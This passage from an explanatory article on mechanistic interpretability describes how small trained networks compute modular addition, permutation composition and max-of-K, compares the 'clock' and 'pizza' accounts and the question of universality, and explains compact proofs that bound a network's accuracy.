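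Nanda and colleagues then approximated the network's logits with a weighted sum of five cosines of the form cos(w_k(a+b−c)). There are about 1.4 million logits, one for each pair of inputs and possible answer. With only the five weights to fit, the sum explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

### What the heads and neurons compute

The third line of evidence concerns individual neurons. Nanda and colleagues approximated each neuron's activation with a degree-two polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single key frequency, which is a weighted sum of these waves and products of two of them. For 433 of the 512 neurons, this explained more than 85% of the variance. The neurons also affect the output through the same frequency. For example, the 44 neurons at frequency 14 affect the logits almost entirely through the sine and cosine at that frequency. The network thus runs five largely separate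 calculations and adds up the results.

Some of the multiplication already takes place in the attention layer. The "=" position gives itself at most 0.4% of its attention on average, so each head in effect divides its attention between a and b. The share that goes to a was close to

½ + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

with one frequency w and its own constants α and β for each head. This formula explained about 98–99% of the variance. To see how it produces a product, leave out the sine terms and suppose that the head copies cos(wa) from the first number and cos(wb) from the second. Its output is then

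½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb))²

and expanding the square gives a term with cos(wa) cos(wb), which is one of the products that the identities need.

Two of the heads work roughly like this, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The other two both follow frequency 42 but with opposite signs, so their variations cancel. Together, these two copy all five key frequencies from a and b in equal parts. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that these heads amplify the signal to compensate. If so, most of the multiplication at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 has to happen in the MLP.

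### Ablation tests

For the fourth line of evidence, Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of the network with what the algorithm predicts, or deleted them:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their polynomials | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten weighted sums of neurons | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the terms for a + b at the key frequencies in every neuron | 0.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
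| Replace the logits with the five fitted cosines | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten weighted sums of neurons | 5.27 |

Without the ten sums, this network does worse than guessing, since a network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of 4.73. Removing even one key frequency from the logits significantly increased the loss. Removing any other single frequency did not increase it, and removing all the non-key frequencies at once lowered it by 70%.

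The network improves when researchers delete most of what is in its logits, as one would expect if the account is correct. If the account had missed something the network relies on, the deletion would have removed it and the loss should have gone up. The loss fell instead, so on balance the deleted components were making the predictions slightly worse, as noise or remnants of memorised examples would. The improvement is also hard to attribute to a flexible fit, because the algorithm determines which terms to keep.

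The improvement is tiny in absolute terms, though, because the network was already almost certain of every answer. The contrast between the deletions is more persuasive, since ten weighted sums are enough for the whole task and removing them leaves nothing useful. Also, because the idealised formula does better than the network, it doesn't describe the network exactly.

Four more runs with different random starting weights gave the same pattern, with three or four key frequencies each. Removing these frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it. The paper's progress measures, which track the algorithm during training, are based on the same two kinds of deletion.

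### How ReLU neurons multiply

The polynomials describe the neurons' output but don't explain how a function that only sets negative numbers to zero can multiply. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that this gap had left the MLP a black box.

The problem would be easier if neurons squared their inputs. Since (u + v)² = u² + 2uv + v², a neuron that adds two numbers and squares the result computes their product along with two unwanted terms, which several neurons together can cancel. Pearce and colleagues prove that five or more evenly spaced squaring neurons solve modular addition exactly. With ReLU the same construction is only approximate, but a network they trained on numbers already placed on a circle still reached perfect accuracy with five neurons and 20 trained weights.

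In both cases the output weights go around the circle twice as fast as the input weights. The reason is that adding the points for a and b gives a point halfway between them:

cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b)/2)

The sum a + b now appears at half its proper angle, so the same sum can appear at two opposite points on the circle. Modulo 67, for instance, 0 + 1 and 34 + 34 both give 1, but their halfway points are on opposite sides. Doubling the angle moves both to the same point.

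Yip and colleagues studied transformers that add modulo 59, with 512 neurons and with attention fixed so that every head weights a and b equally. This leaves all the multiplication to the MLP. Most neurons had the same main frequency in their input and output. For a neuron with frequency w and phase shift φ, the input was close to cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ), apart from a factor shared by all neurons at that frequency. Its output weight for answer c was close to a multiple of cos(wc + 2φ). In the model they examined most closely, the phases were spread roughly evenly around the circle.

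The logit for c is a sum over these neurons, and Yip and colleagues interpret it as numerical integration. To estimate the area under a curve, one can divide it into narrow rectangles and add up their areas. Here each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its phase determines where the rectangle stands and how high it is, and the size of its weights determines the width. With enough neurons the total approaches

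∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is the cosine that step 3 of the algorithm calls for.

To prove this, let θ = w(a+b)/2 + φ and D = w(a+b−c). The second factor becomes cos(2θ − D), which equals cos 2θ cos D + sin 2θ sin D. ReLU(cos θ) has the same value at θ and −θ, while sin 2θ changes sign, so the sine term integrates to zero over the full circle. This leaves cos D times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2, where cos θ is positive. That integral is ⅔.

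The errors of neurons with different phases cancel, so no neuron has to multiply accurately by itself. An earlier workshop paper, *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration* by Yip, Agrawal and Gross (2024), concludes that neurons can combine to produce continuous quantities as well as act as on-off switches for features. The phases do not have to be evenly spaced if there are enough of them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that with random input phases and a matching output phase, the probability of a correct answer approaches one as the number of neurons grows.

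### How well the integral fits

In Yip and colleagues' main model, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by 3–5% at the four key frequencies. They also used the integral to prove bounds on the MLP's error. The account fitted less well across all 151 models they trained from different random starts. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency on both sides, and in 78 of those 100 the doubled phase held closely at every key frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports doubled and evenly spread phases in networks with one hidden layer that add modulo 23.

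The shared factor, the size of cos(w(a−b)/2), scales everything that a frequency contributes to the logits. When a and b are almost half a turn apart, the factor is close to zero and the frequency helps little. This weakness is typical of a variant known as the "pizza" algorithm.

Yip and colleagues found that the neurons partly compensate when the shared factor is near zero. Most of them also respond to a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b−c)) to the logit. In that case, cos(w(a−b)) is near −1, so the extra term favours the correct answer when the main term fails. As a result, cosines without the shared factor explained 98% of the variance in the logits, compared with 86% for cosines with it.

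All of these models had fixed attention, so the integral may not explain the network that adds modulo 113. It probably applies in part, since two heads in that network also deliver a and b to the MLP in equal amounts. But at frequencies 35 and 52, the MLP receives products that attention has already computed. The 79 neurons that don't fit a single frequency well also remain unexplained. The loss fell when Nanda and colleagues kept only the terms for a + b in every neuron, so addition doesn't seem to require anything else those neurons compute.

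## Do different networks learn the same algorithm?

Nanda and colleagues explained one network trained to do addition in detail and checked four more runs. Whether their explanation applies to other networks depends on the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar internal solutions. If the hypothesis is right, researchers can work out a mechanism in a small network and expect to find it in others. Otherwise, they will have to interpret each network separately, probably with automated tools.

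Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish strong and weak versions of the hypothesis. Under strong universality, all networks trained in similar ways contain the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, they draw on the same family of solutions, but which ones a given network learns is somewhat arbitrary. The number of key frequencies varied across Nanda and colleagues' five runs, which counts against the strong version. It is harder to tell whether networks also use those frequencies differently.

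### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that they do. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59 and compared a standard model with one whose attention is constant, so that it always weights a and b equally. Both place the numbers on circles. In the standard model they saw the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described, and they named it the "clock" because it adds angles. For a circle of frequency w, the clock gives answer c the logit

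clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Constant attention cannot multiply anything. The second model instead starts from the midpoint between the points for a and b:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to work out which line it is on. These lines cut the disc into thin slices, which is why Zhong and colleagues called the algorithm the "pizza". Absolute values are enough for the job, and two ReLU neurons can produce an absolute value. If x and y are the midpoint's coordinates, then |x| − |y| is roughly |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b)), because |cos t| − |sin t| never differs from cos 2t by more than about 0.17. Rotating the midpoint by 45 degrees and doing the same gives the matching sine. The output weights then combine the two into

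pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The formulas differ only in the pizza formula's leading factor, which is the distance from the centre to the midpoint of a and b. This factor is zero when a and b are opposite each other. On an ordinary clock face, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the pizza algorithm cannot distinguish the two pairs even though their sums are 8 and 10. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the factor is only about 0.027 for the nearest cases.

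Using several circles reduces the problem, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the constant-attention model, its accuracy was 32.8% and fell to zero at particular values of a − b. With six circles it was 100%. Three of the six are companions to the other three, with every number at twice its original angle, so numbers that are opposite on the original circle are close together on its companion. Each companion adds the same corrective term that Yip and colleagues later found in individual neurons, so it helps just where the original circle fails. In this model the companions contributed little by the end of training, and on their own they gave an accuracy of only 16.7%.

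### Measurements that separated the two models

The pizza algorithm depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so a small change to a's embedding has the same effect on a logit as the same change to b's. The clock algorithm multiplies the embeddings, so the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Zhong and colleagues measured this difference using gradient symmetry. For 100 random combinations of inputs and output, they calculated how the logit responds to each embedding and compared the directions of the two responses, where 100% means the directions are identical. The constant-attention model scored 99.37% and the standard model 33.36%.

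Another measure, distance irrelevance, is based on the pizza algorithm's weakness. If the front factor is present, the logit of the correct answer should depend on the difference between a and b. Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of correct logits among pairs with the same difference, divided by their spread over all pairs, so a low value suggests the pizza algorithm. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention model and 0.85 for the standard one.

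Zhong and colleagues also fitted both formulas to the logits of the constant-attention model, one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. The clock formula is the pizza formula without its front factor, so it would fit fairly well even if the model followed the pizza formula exactly.

They then built transformers that blended constant and trainable attention in different proportions. As the share of trainable attention rose, the measurements switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. Wider networks needed a larger share to switch, perhaps because extra width helps the MLP more than it helps attention. Some networks seemed to use the clock algorithm on some circles and the pizza algorithm on others.

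Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers met the strict criterion for circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the study of these networks' algorithms for future work.

### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are two implementations of one algorithm. They model this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a calculation modulo 91 into one modulo 7 and another modulo 13. If the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, the only possibility from 0 to 90 is 10. The numbers that share a remainder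 form a coset, and the answer is the only number in both cosets.

A prime such as 59 or 113 has no smaller factors to split it into. McCracken and colleagues therefore loosen the idea to approximate cosets. A small example shows the difference. Modulo 12, a neuron that follows a cosine of frequency 3 has the value 1 at 0, 4 and 8 and is zero or negative everywhere else. After ReLU it is active only on the multiples of 4, which are an exact coset. Modulo 13, the same frequency no longer fits evenly around the circle:

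| Number | 0 | 4 or 9 | 5 or 8 | 1 or 12 | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of frequency 3, modulo 13 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.12 | negative |

Counting in fours from 0 gives 4, 8 and 12 in one direction and 9, 5 and 1 in the other, and the value falls with each step. The neuron is active on 0 and these six numbers, and most active near 0. An approximate coset is a run of numbers like this one, within a few steps of a centre. The frequency determines the step size.

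Each frequency thus provides a blurred version of a remainder, and the network adds up what several frequencies indicate. McCracken and colleagues prove how many are enough. Suppose a network gives equal weight to m frequencies chosen at random, and n is the modulus. The correct answer then beats every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

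The required number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of n, written O(log n). For a 90% chance of a lead above 0.1m, a modulus of 113 requires six frequencies, and one of 1,130 requires only eight. In trained MLPs, clocks and pizzas, the number of frequencies did follow a logarithmic curve closely, for both prime and composite moduli. However, MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learned every available frequency. Adding either an embedding or another hidden layer greatly reduced the number, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

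This doesn't settle whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. According to the central theorem, neurons with wave-shaped inputs are active only on approximate cosets or combinations of them. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every sinusoidal function satisfies the theorem, so it would be true of both a pure clock and a pure pizza. The comparison with remainders is also loose when the modulus is prime. Knowing a remainder modulo 7 leaves thirteen candidates modulo 91, whereas a single frequency modulo 113 already ranks the right answer first, if only by a small margin. The logarithmic growth is more informative because it could have turned out false. So is the finding that networks trained modulo 66, which isn't prime, tended to use frequencies with exact cosets. Both are real regularities, but they concern which frequencies a network uses, not how it combines a with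 b.

### The same disc in both models

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, made a more direct challenge in December 2025. They downloaded the original clock and pizza models and looked at the inputs to the neurons just before ReLU, one frequency at a time. In the first layer, a typical neuron's input is close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

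where φ and ψ are phases that differ from neuron to neuron. If the two phases are equal in each neuron, all the neurons at that frequency depend on just two numbers, cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). Plotted for every pair of inputs, these form a disc, which is the pizza's midpoint at double size. If the phases are unrelated, the neurons depend on four numbers, and the points lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

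Both downloaded models had the pizza's disc, which nobody had expected in the clock. In each model, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained 703 networks of each of four kinds. Transformers with constant attention and with trainable attention mostly had nearly equal phases, while MLPs that receive the two embeddings side by side had the torus. They concluded that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice" and that the two kinds of transformer implement the same algorithm.

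The disc result is convincing and hard to reconcile with a clock in which attention completes the addition and passes the neurons a point for a + b. But having the same shape before ReLU doesn't show that networks use the same algorithm, because the computations before and after it can differ.

Networks whose neurons receive a disc, as in the pizza algorithm, can produce logits that fit either the clock or the pizza formula better. Yip and colleagues studied networks with fixed attention, so the neurons received a disc at each main frequency. The clock formula still fitted the logits better, because the neurons largely correct for the front factor. When Zhong and colleagues isolated the circles in their own constant-attention model, the pizza formula fitted better.

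The disc records which values reach the neurons for the 3,481 possible pairs, but not how the network produces them. Gradient symmetry depends on how the network produces them, because it reflects what would happen if an embedding changed. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated it for every combination of inputs and output. On a scale where zero means identical distributions, the gap between the two kinds of transformer was 0.78, compared with 1.35 between their two kinds of MLP. In the text, they describe the transformers as close together, but their table labels this gap a "very strong difference". Distance irrelevance separated the transformers less, at 0.21, and some individual models overlap on both measures.

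They also found that some neurons in the model with trainable attention receive a wave in a + b as well as the usual sum of two waves. So attention must already have done some multiplying, as it does in the network that adds modulo 113.

The clock and the pizza are therefore better understood as two ends of a range than as two separate kinds of network. Transformers with trainable attention seem to work mostly like the pizza, with varying amounts of clock-like multiplication. The circular networks all use a few frequencies and produce logits that peak at the correct answer.

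Networks that learn the same algorithm can still differ in how well they withstand damage and how quickly they adapt to a new task, so knowing the algorithm is not enough to predict either. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons to add modulo 31, and varied the rule that turns errors into weight changes. Every rule that produced grokking led to the same Fourier-based calculation. The usual rule concentrated this calculation in the equivalent of 154 neurons in the first hidden layer. When the researchers gave every neuron a learning signal of equal size, the figure rose to 254, while test accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%. The spread-out networks coped better when neurons were deleted, but the concentrated ones adapted about twice as fast to subtraction.

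### Permutations: representations or cosets?

A similar dispute arose over a harder family of tasks. Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and that each have an inverse. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another group, called S5. Order matters in S5, because swapping two objects and then rotating all five usually gives a different result from rotating them first. The network receives two rearrangements, a and b, and must output the single rearrangement, ab, that has the same effect as applying both in sequence.

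Chughtai and colleagues proposed one algorithm for all finite groups. It uses a representation, which assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations. ρ(a) denotes the matrix for operation a.

1. The embeddings turn a and b into ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The neurons multiply the two matrices, which gives ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the operation that undoes c.

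If c is the right answer, the product in step 3 is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock is a special case of this algorithm.

In a network trained on S5, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. One is the sign, a single number that indicates whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. The other is the "standard" representation, which uses four-by-four matrices. Removing the standard representation of ab from the neurons raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, yet this representation made up only 11.3% of the variance in those neurons. Chughtai and colleagues could not fully explain how ReLU neurons multiply the matrices.

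"A Toy Model of Universality" reports that MLPs and transformers learned the same algorithm for seven groups, but not always with the same representations. Across 50 random initializations on S5, most networks learned the sign and standard representations, but some learned others, and the number of representations also varied. The paper therefore argues for weak universality, in which networks share a general algorithm but differ in its details, and against strong universality, in which the details would also match.

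Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment on S5 and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that most neurons had only a few distinct input values, each shared by all the rearrangements in a coset. For example, one such coset contains all the rearrangements that move the object in place 1 to place 3.

In a typical neuron, one part of the input depends on where a moves the object in place 1, and is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for places 1 to 5. The other part depends on which place b moves to place 5, and is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4. The two parts cancel exactly when the places match, meaning that a and b together take the object from place 1 to place 5. ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect those mismatches. Twenty-five such tests, one for each starting place and destination,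 are enough to identify any rearrangement of five objects.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5. In 126 of them, removing every neuron that did not follow cosets left the accuracy unchanged. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced the loss, as expected if only the difference between zero and non-zero totals matters. Apart from the sign, they found no evidence of matrix multiplication. They argue that the logits resemble traces because the network in effect counts the cosets that ab and c share, and this count correlates with the trace.

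Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, showed that each side had described part of the same structure. The four-dimensional space of the standard representation contains five evenly spaced vectors, which each of the 120 matrices permutes. A neuron's input from *a* measures how far one of these vectors points in a fixed direction after *a*'s matrix is applied to it. The input can therefore take at most five values, which explains the cosets, and it comes from a single representation, which explains what Chughtai and colleagues saw.

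Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input from one rearrangement has this form exactly when it both follows cosets and belongs to a single representation. Neither property implies the other, since a function can be constant on cosets and still mix several representations, and the trace of the standard representation isn't constant on cosets. Both older accounts were therefore incomplete. Representations alone don't explain what the ReLU does, and cosets alone allow many choices of weights, some of which would perform badly.

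The combined account also explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. S5 has two four-dimensional representations, but networks learn the standard one far more often. The standard representation's smallest set of shuffled vectors has five members, while the other's has ten. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so the standard representation needs 25 neurons and the other needs 100. Across all the representations of S5, networks more often learned those with smaller sets.

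The explanation still covers only about half of the 100 networks that Wu and colleagues trained, which they discovered when they tried to use it to prove the networks' accuracy. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account cannot describe, and the results went in the same direction. Stander and colleagues' results are therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, though different results could have counted against it. This matters for McCracken and colleagues' conjecture that approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on any group, because the conjecture relies on the coset result.

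*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) gave theoretical support for the role of representations. Cosets may also play a role, since a neuron can have both properties. No one can yet predict which representations a particular network will learn, and *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, lists this as an open problem. It matters, according to the survey, because two networks with equally low training loss may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs if they have learned different solutions.

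### Multiplication as addition

According to *The Discrete-Log Clock*, networks trained to multiply modulo a prime appeared to be an exception to universality because of the order in which researchers had listed the numbers. Earlier studies had found that these networks use all the frequencies instead of a few, which suggested an algorithm unlike the one for addition.

Modulo a prime, the powers of a suitably chosen number run through every number except zero. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 do this:

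| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The exponent is the number's discrete logarithm. Multiplying 4 by 6 means adding their exponents, 4 and 3, to get 7. The powers repeat every six steps, so 7 is equivalent to 1, and the answer is 3, which matches the remainder when 24 is divided by 7. In the same way, multiplication modulo 113 becomes addition modulo 112.

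A wave that rises and falls smoothly along the sequence 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 looks irregular when the numbers are in their usual order, so a Fourier transform in that order needs many frequencies to reproduce it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* compares the two orders in a one-layer transformer with the same architecture and training settings that Nanda and colleagues used for addition. In the usual order, no frequency stood out in the embedding. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 for an even spread and approaches 1 when a few frequencies dominate, was 0.07. When the numbers were ordered by discrete logarithm, it was 0.58, and there were four key frequencies. In this order, 496 of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of their variation at a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order.

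The earlier measurements were correct, but they did not show that the network lacked a simple structure. A network can look complicated only because the set of waves used in the Fourier transform, called its basis, does not suit the network's task. Similarly, two networks may look different only because they run the same algorithm on differently labelled inputs. Researchers could use group theory to choose which labels to try here, but they have no comparable guide for most of what a language model learns.

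The result held for ten primes between 59 and 113. Modulo 113, it held for about 80% of random starts, with different key frequencies from run to run. The evidence is weaker than for addition because it consists of periodic patterns in the weights and neurons, without ablations like those Nanda and colleagues ran. *The Discrete-Log Clock* also reports a two-layer transformer that computes powers modulo 41 with perfect accuracy, but nobody has yet worked out how it does this.

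## Proving that an explanation is correct

The dispute over permutation networks was hard to settle partly because both sides had ablations that seemed to support them. But ablations do not measure how much of a network an explanation leaves out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), proposes the stricter test of using the explanation to write a short proof that the network reaches a certain accuracy.

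We can always prove a network's accuracy without understanding how it works, by running it on every input and counting the correct answers. This brute-force proof is exact but very long. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. A good explanation should let us prove a high accuracy with far less calculation than brute force.

Each proof consists of a program that calculates a number from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A mistaken explanation therefore leads to a weak guarantee, not a false one. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, because a written record of the calculation would make up nearly all of the proof. They treat the weights as exact real numbers and leave rounding errors for later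 work.

### Finding the largest number

Gross and colleagues studied a task called max-of-K, in which a network reads K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. The main experiment uses lists of four numbers, the longest for which brute force was feasible. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 such lists. The network is a one-layer transformer with a single attention head, no MLP and 32 numbers in the residual stream at each position. The researchers trained 151 of these networks from different random seeds, each on less than 2.5% of the possible lists. The networks' average accuracy on all inputs was 99.92%.

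The networks attend to the largest number and copy it. The QK circuit gives larger numbers higher scores, almost regardless of which number comes last, and each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4. If the list is 17, 42, 8, 40, then 42 gets about 92% of the attention and 40 gets nearly all the rest. The OV circuit raises the logit of whichever number the head attends to, so the network outputs 42. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one list in 7,000. The order of the numbers and the direct path from embedding to unembedding have very little effect.

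### From brute force to shorter proofs

The first shortcut relies on the fact that a head's output is a weighted average. Gross and colleagues use this to prove that if the network is right on every one of certain simpler lists, it must also be right on a mixed list. For 17, 42, 8, 40, the simpler lists have 42 as their largest number and 40 at the end, and fill the other places from either 42, 40 and 17 or 42, 40 and 8. The proof therefore only needs to consider combinations of three numbers (the largest, the last and one other), and it assumes the worst possible order for each combination. Its length grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, so Gross and colleagues call it the cubic proof.

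Even shorter proofs cannot go through every combination of three numbers, so they need the explanation of the network. Small numbers get little attention, so it hardly matters which small numbers are in the list. The proof can group all the numbers that are far enough below the largest and assume that the head copies the most harmful of them. It counts a list as a failure if another number is too close to the largest. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, this rule alone counted about 6.9% of the lists as failures.

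Considering the parts of the network separately also weakens the bound. In its worst case, the direct path might favour the wrong answer 12, while the attention head's worst case favours the wrong answer 50. Adding the two worst cases overstates the possible error, because they support different answers. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by including the direct path's average effect on each answer in the calculation for the head, so they only have to bound the variation around that average separately. This step doubled the guaranteed accuracy with almost no extra computation.

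| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Unexplained dimensions (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| Subcubic without the averaging step | 2 million | 8,000 | 34.9% |
| Subcubic, without multiplying out the QK circuit | 2 million | 4,000 | 31.6% |

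The accuracies are averages over the 151 networks. The unexplained dimensions are the numbers that have to be calculated from the network for a proof because the explanation doesn't predict them. For brute force, these are the 64 logits for each of the 16.8 million inputs.

### Length, tightness and understanding

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the subcubic proof. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained but also gave looser bounds, so the proofs that used the most understanding of the network gave the worst guarantees. This is a less serious problem than it seems, because those proofs were also the shortest, and simplifying the description of a network nearly always loses some detail.

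A fairer comparison holds the type of proof fixed. Some subcubic proofs replace the QK circuit with its largest component, in which attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. This component is typically about 620 times as large as the next one, but the ratio differs between networks. A higher ratio means the explanation fits better, and the bound tended to be tighter. Even where this trend was clearest, the ratio accounted for only 41% of the variation in the bounds.

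The cubic proof saves much more computation on longer lists. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, while the cubic proof took less than two minutes. The proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 94.1% for five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for 20. The true accuracy, estimated from samples, was 99.5% or higher for all three lengths, so the gap between guaranteed and estimated accuracy widened as the lists grew.

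### Structureless errors

The main obstacle to short proofs is a type of error that Gross and colleagues call "structureless", which hardly affects the network itself. The QK circuit is a product of four matrices, and multiplying them out takes much of the computation that a short proof is meant to save. A researcher can instead keep the largest components of each matrix and bound the effect the remainders could have. The structureless errors come from these remainders, which look like random noise.

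In the network they examined most closely, the attention scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7 before scaling. The product of the four remainders changes the difference between any two scores by less than 1.85, which is too little to matter much. But a proof that avoids multiplying them has to allow for all four errors reinforcing one another. Limiting each matrix by the most it can stretch a vector gives a bound of about 43, or six times the difference between neighbouring numbers. The Frobenius norm takes less computation, but it gives a bound of 2,732, several times the difference in score between 0 and 63. Another method, whose computation also grows only in proportion to the number of weights, gives 97.

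The errors mostly cancel when the matrices are multiplied, but there may be no short explanation of why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect this is common in neural networks, where small errors could in principle grow from layer to layer but usually don't. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, which is closer to the standard ARC uses for the networks in *AlgZoo*. Such an estimate would be easier to obtain but would no longer rule out a rare and serious failure.

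### A bound for modular addition

The max-of-K networks have no MLP, but Yip and colleagues applied the method to the MLP in their modular addition networks. They interpret the MLP as performing numerical integration, with each neuron supplying one rectangle under a curve. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so at any point the gap between a rectangle and the curve is at most twice the distance from the place where the neuron samples the curve. Adding up these maximum gaps gives an upper limit on the total error. Because the maximum slope is the same for all inputs and answers, one calculation covers them all, and its length grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. A second term in the limit accounts for neurons whose output phase is not exactly double their input phase.

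In Yip and colleagues' main network, the proof limited the relative error to between 48% and 70%, depending on the frequency. An MLP that contributed nothing would have an error of 100%, so the bound is informative, but it is more than ten times the true error of 3–5%. The proof assumes that the curve is at its steepest everywhere and that all the errors add up. In the network, overlaps between rectangles are often next to gaps, and the errors partly cancel. The researchers do not know how to account for this cancellation efficiently.

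They repeated the calculation for each key frequency in the 100 networks whose neurons had matching input and output frequencies. In 82% of these cases the true errors were all below 10%, and the median bound was 40%. The bounds apply only to the MLP's output, so they do not guarantee that the network gets any particular sum right.

### Guarantees for permutation networks

Wu and colleagues proved bounds on accuracy for 100 networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. Their program first uses the explanation to build an idealised copy of the network, in which every neuron follows its assigned representation and set of vectors exactly. By symmetry, the gap between the copy's logit for the correct answer and its next-highest logit is the same for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, so the program can find this gap by running the copy once. For each pair, the program then calculates a limit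 on how far the real network's logits could differ from the copy's. If the gap is larger than this limit, the real network must also give the correct answer.

This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The saving is modest, but it would increase for larger groups. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. The average guarantee across all 100 was only 50.4%, because most of the others got a guarantee of 0%, even though every network was perfectly accurate.

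Many of the failures had identifiable causes. Every neuron in a circuit should measure its vectors against the same fixed direction, but in some networks the direction varied. These networks also had larger weights and a higher loss, which suggests training had found a poorer solution. In other networks, some of the required pairs of vectors had no neuron. Either problem breaks the symmetry the proof relies on. Among the 55 networks with neither problem, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

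### Proofs compared with ablations

Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation". An ordinary ablation replaces the unexplained part of a network with zero or an average, while a proof in effect replaces it with the values that would do the most harm. When they removed the effect of position on attention in the max-of-4 networks, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. The networks can therefore do without that information on average, but removing it could still cause errors on some lists. The cubic proof assumes the most harmful order for each combination of numbers and still guarantees 95.3% accuracy. Because the proof covers the inputs group by group, it can also give a guarantee for a different mix of inputs, such as one with more difficult lists.

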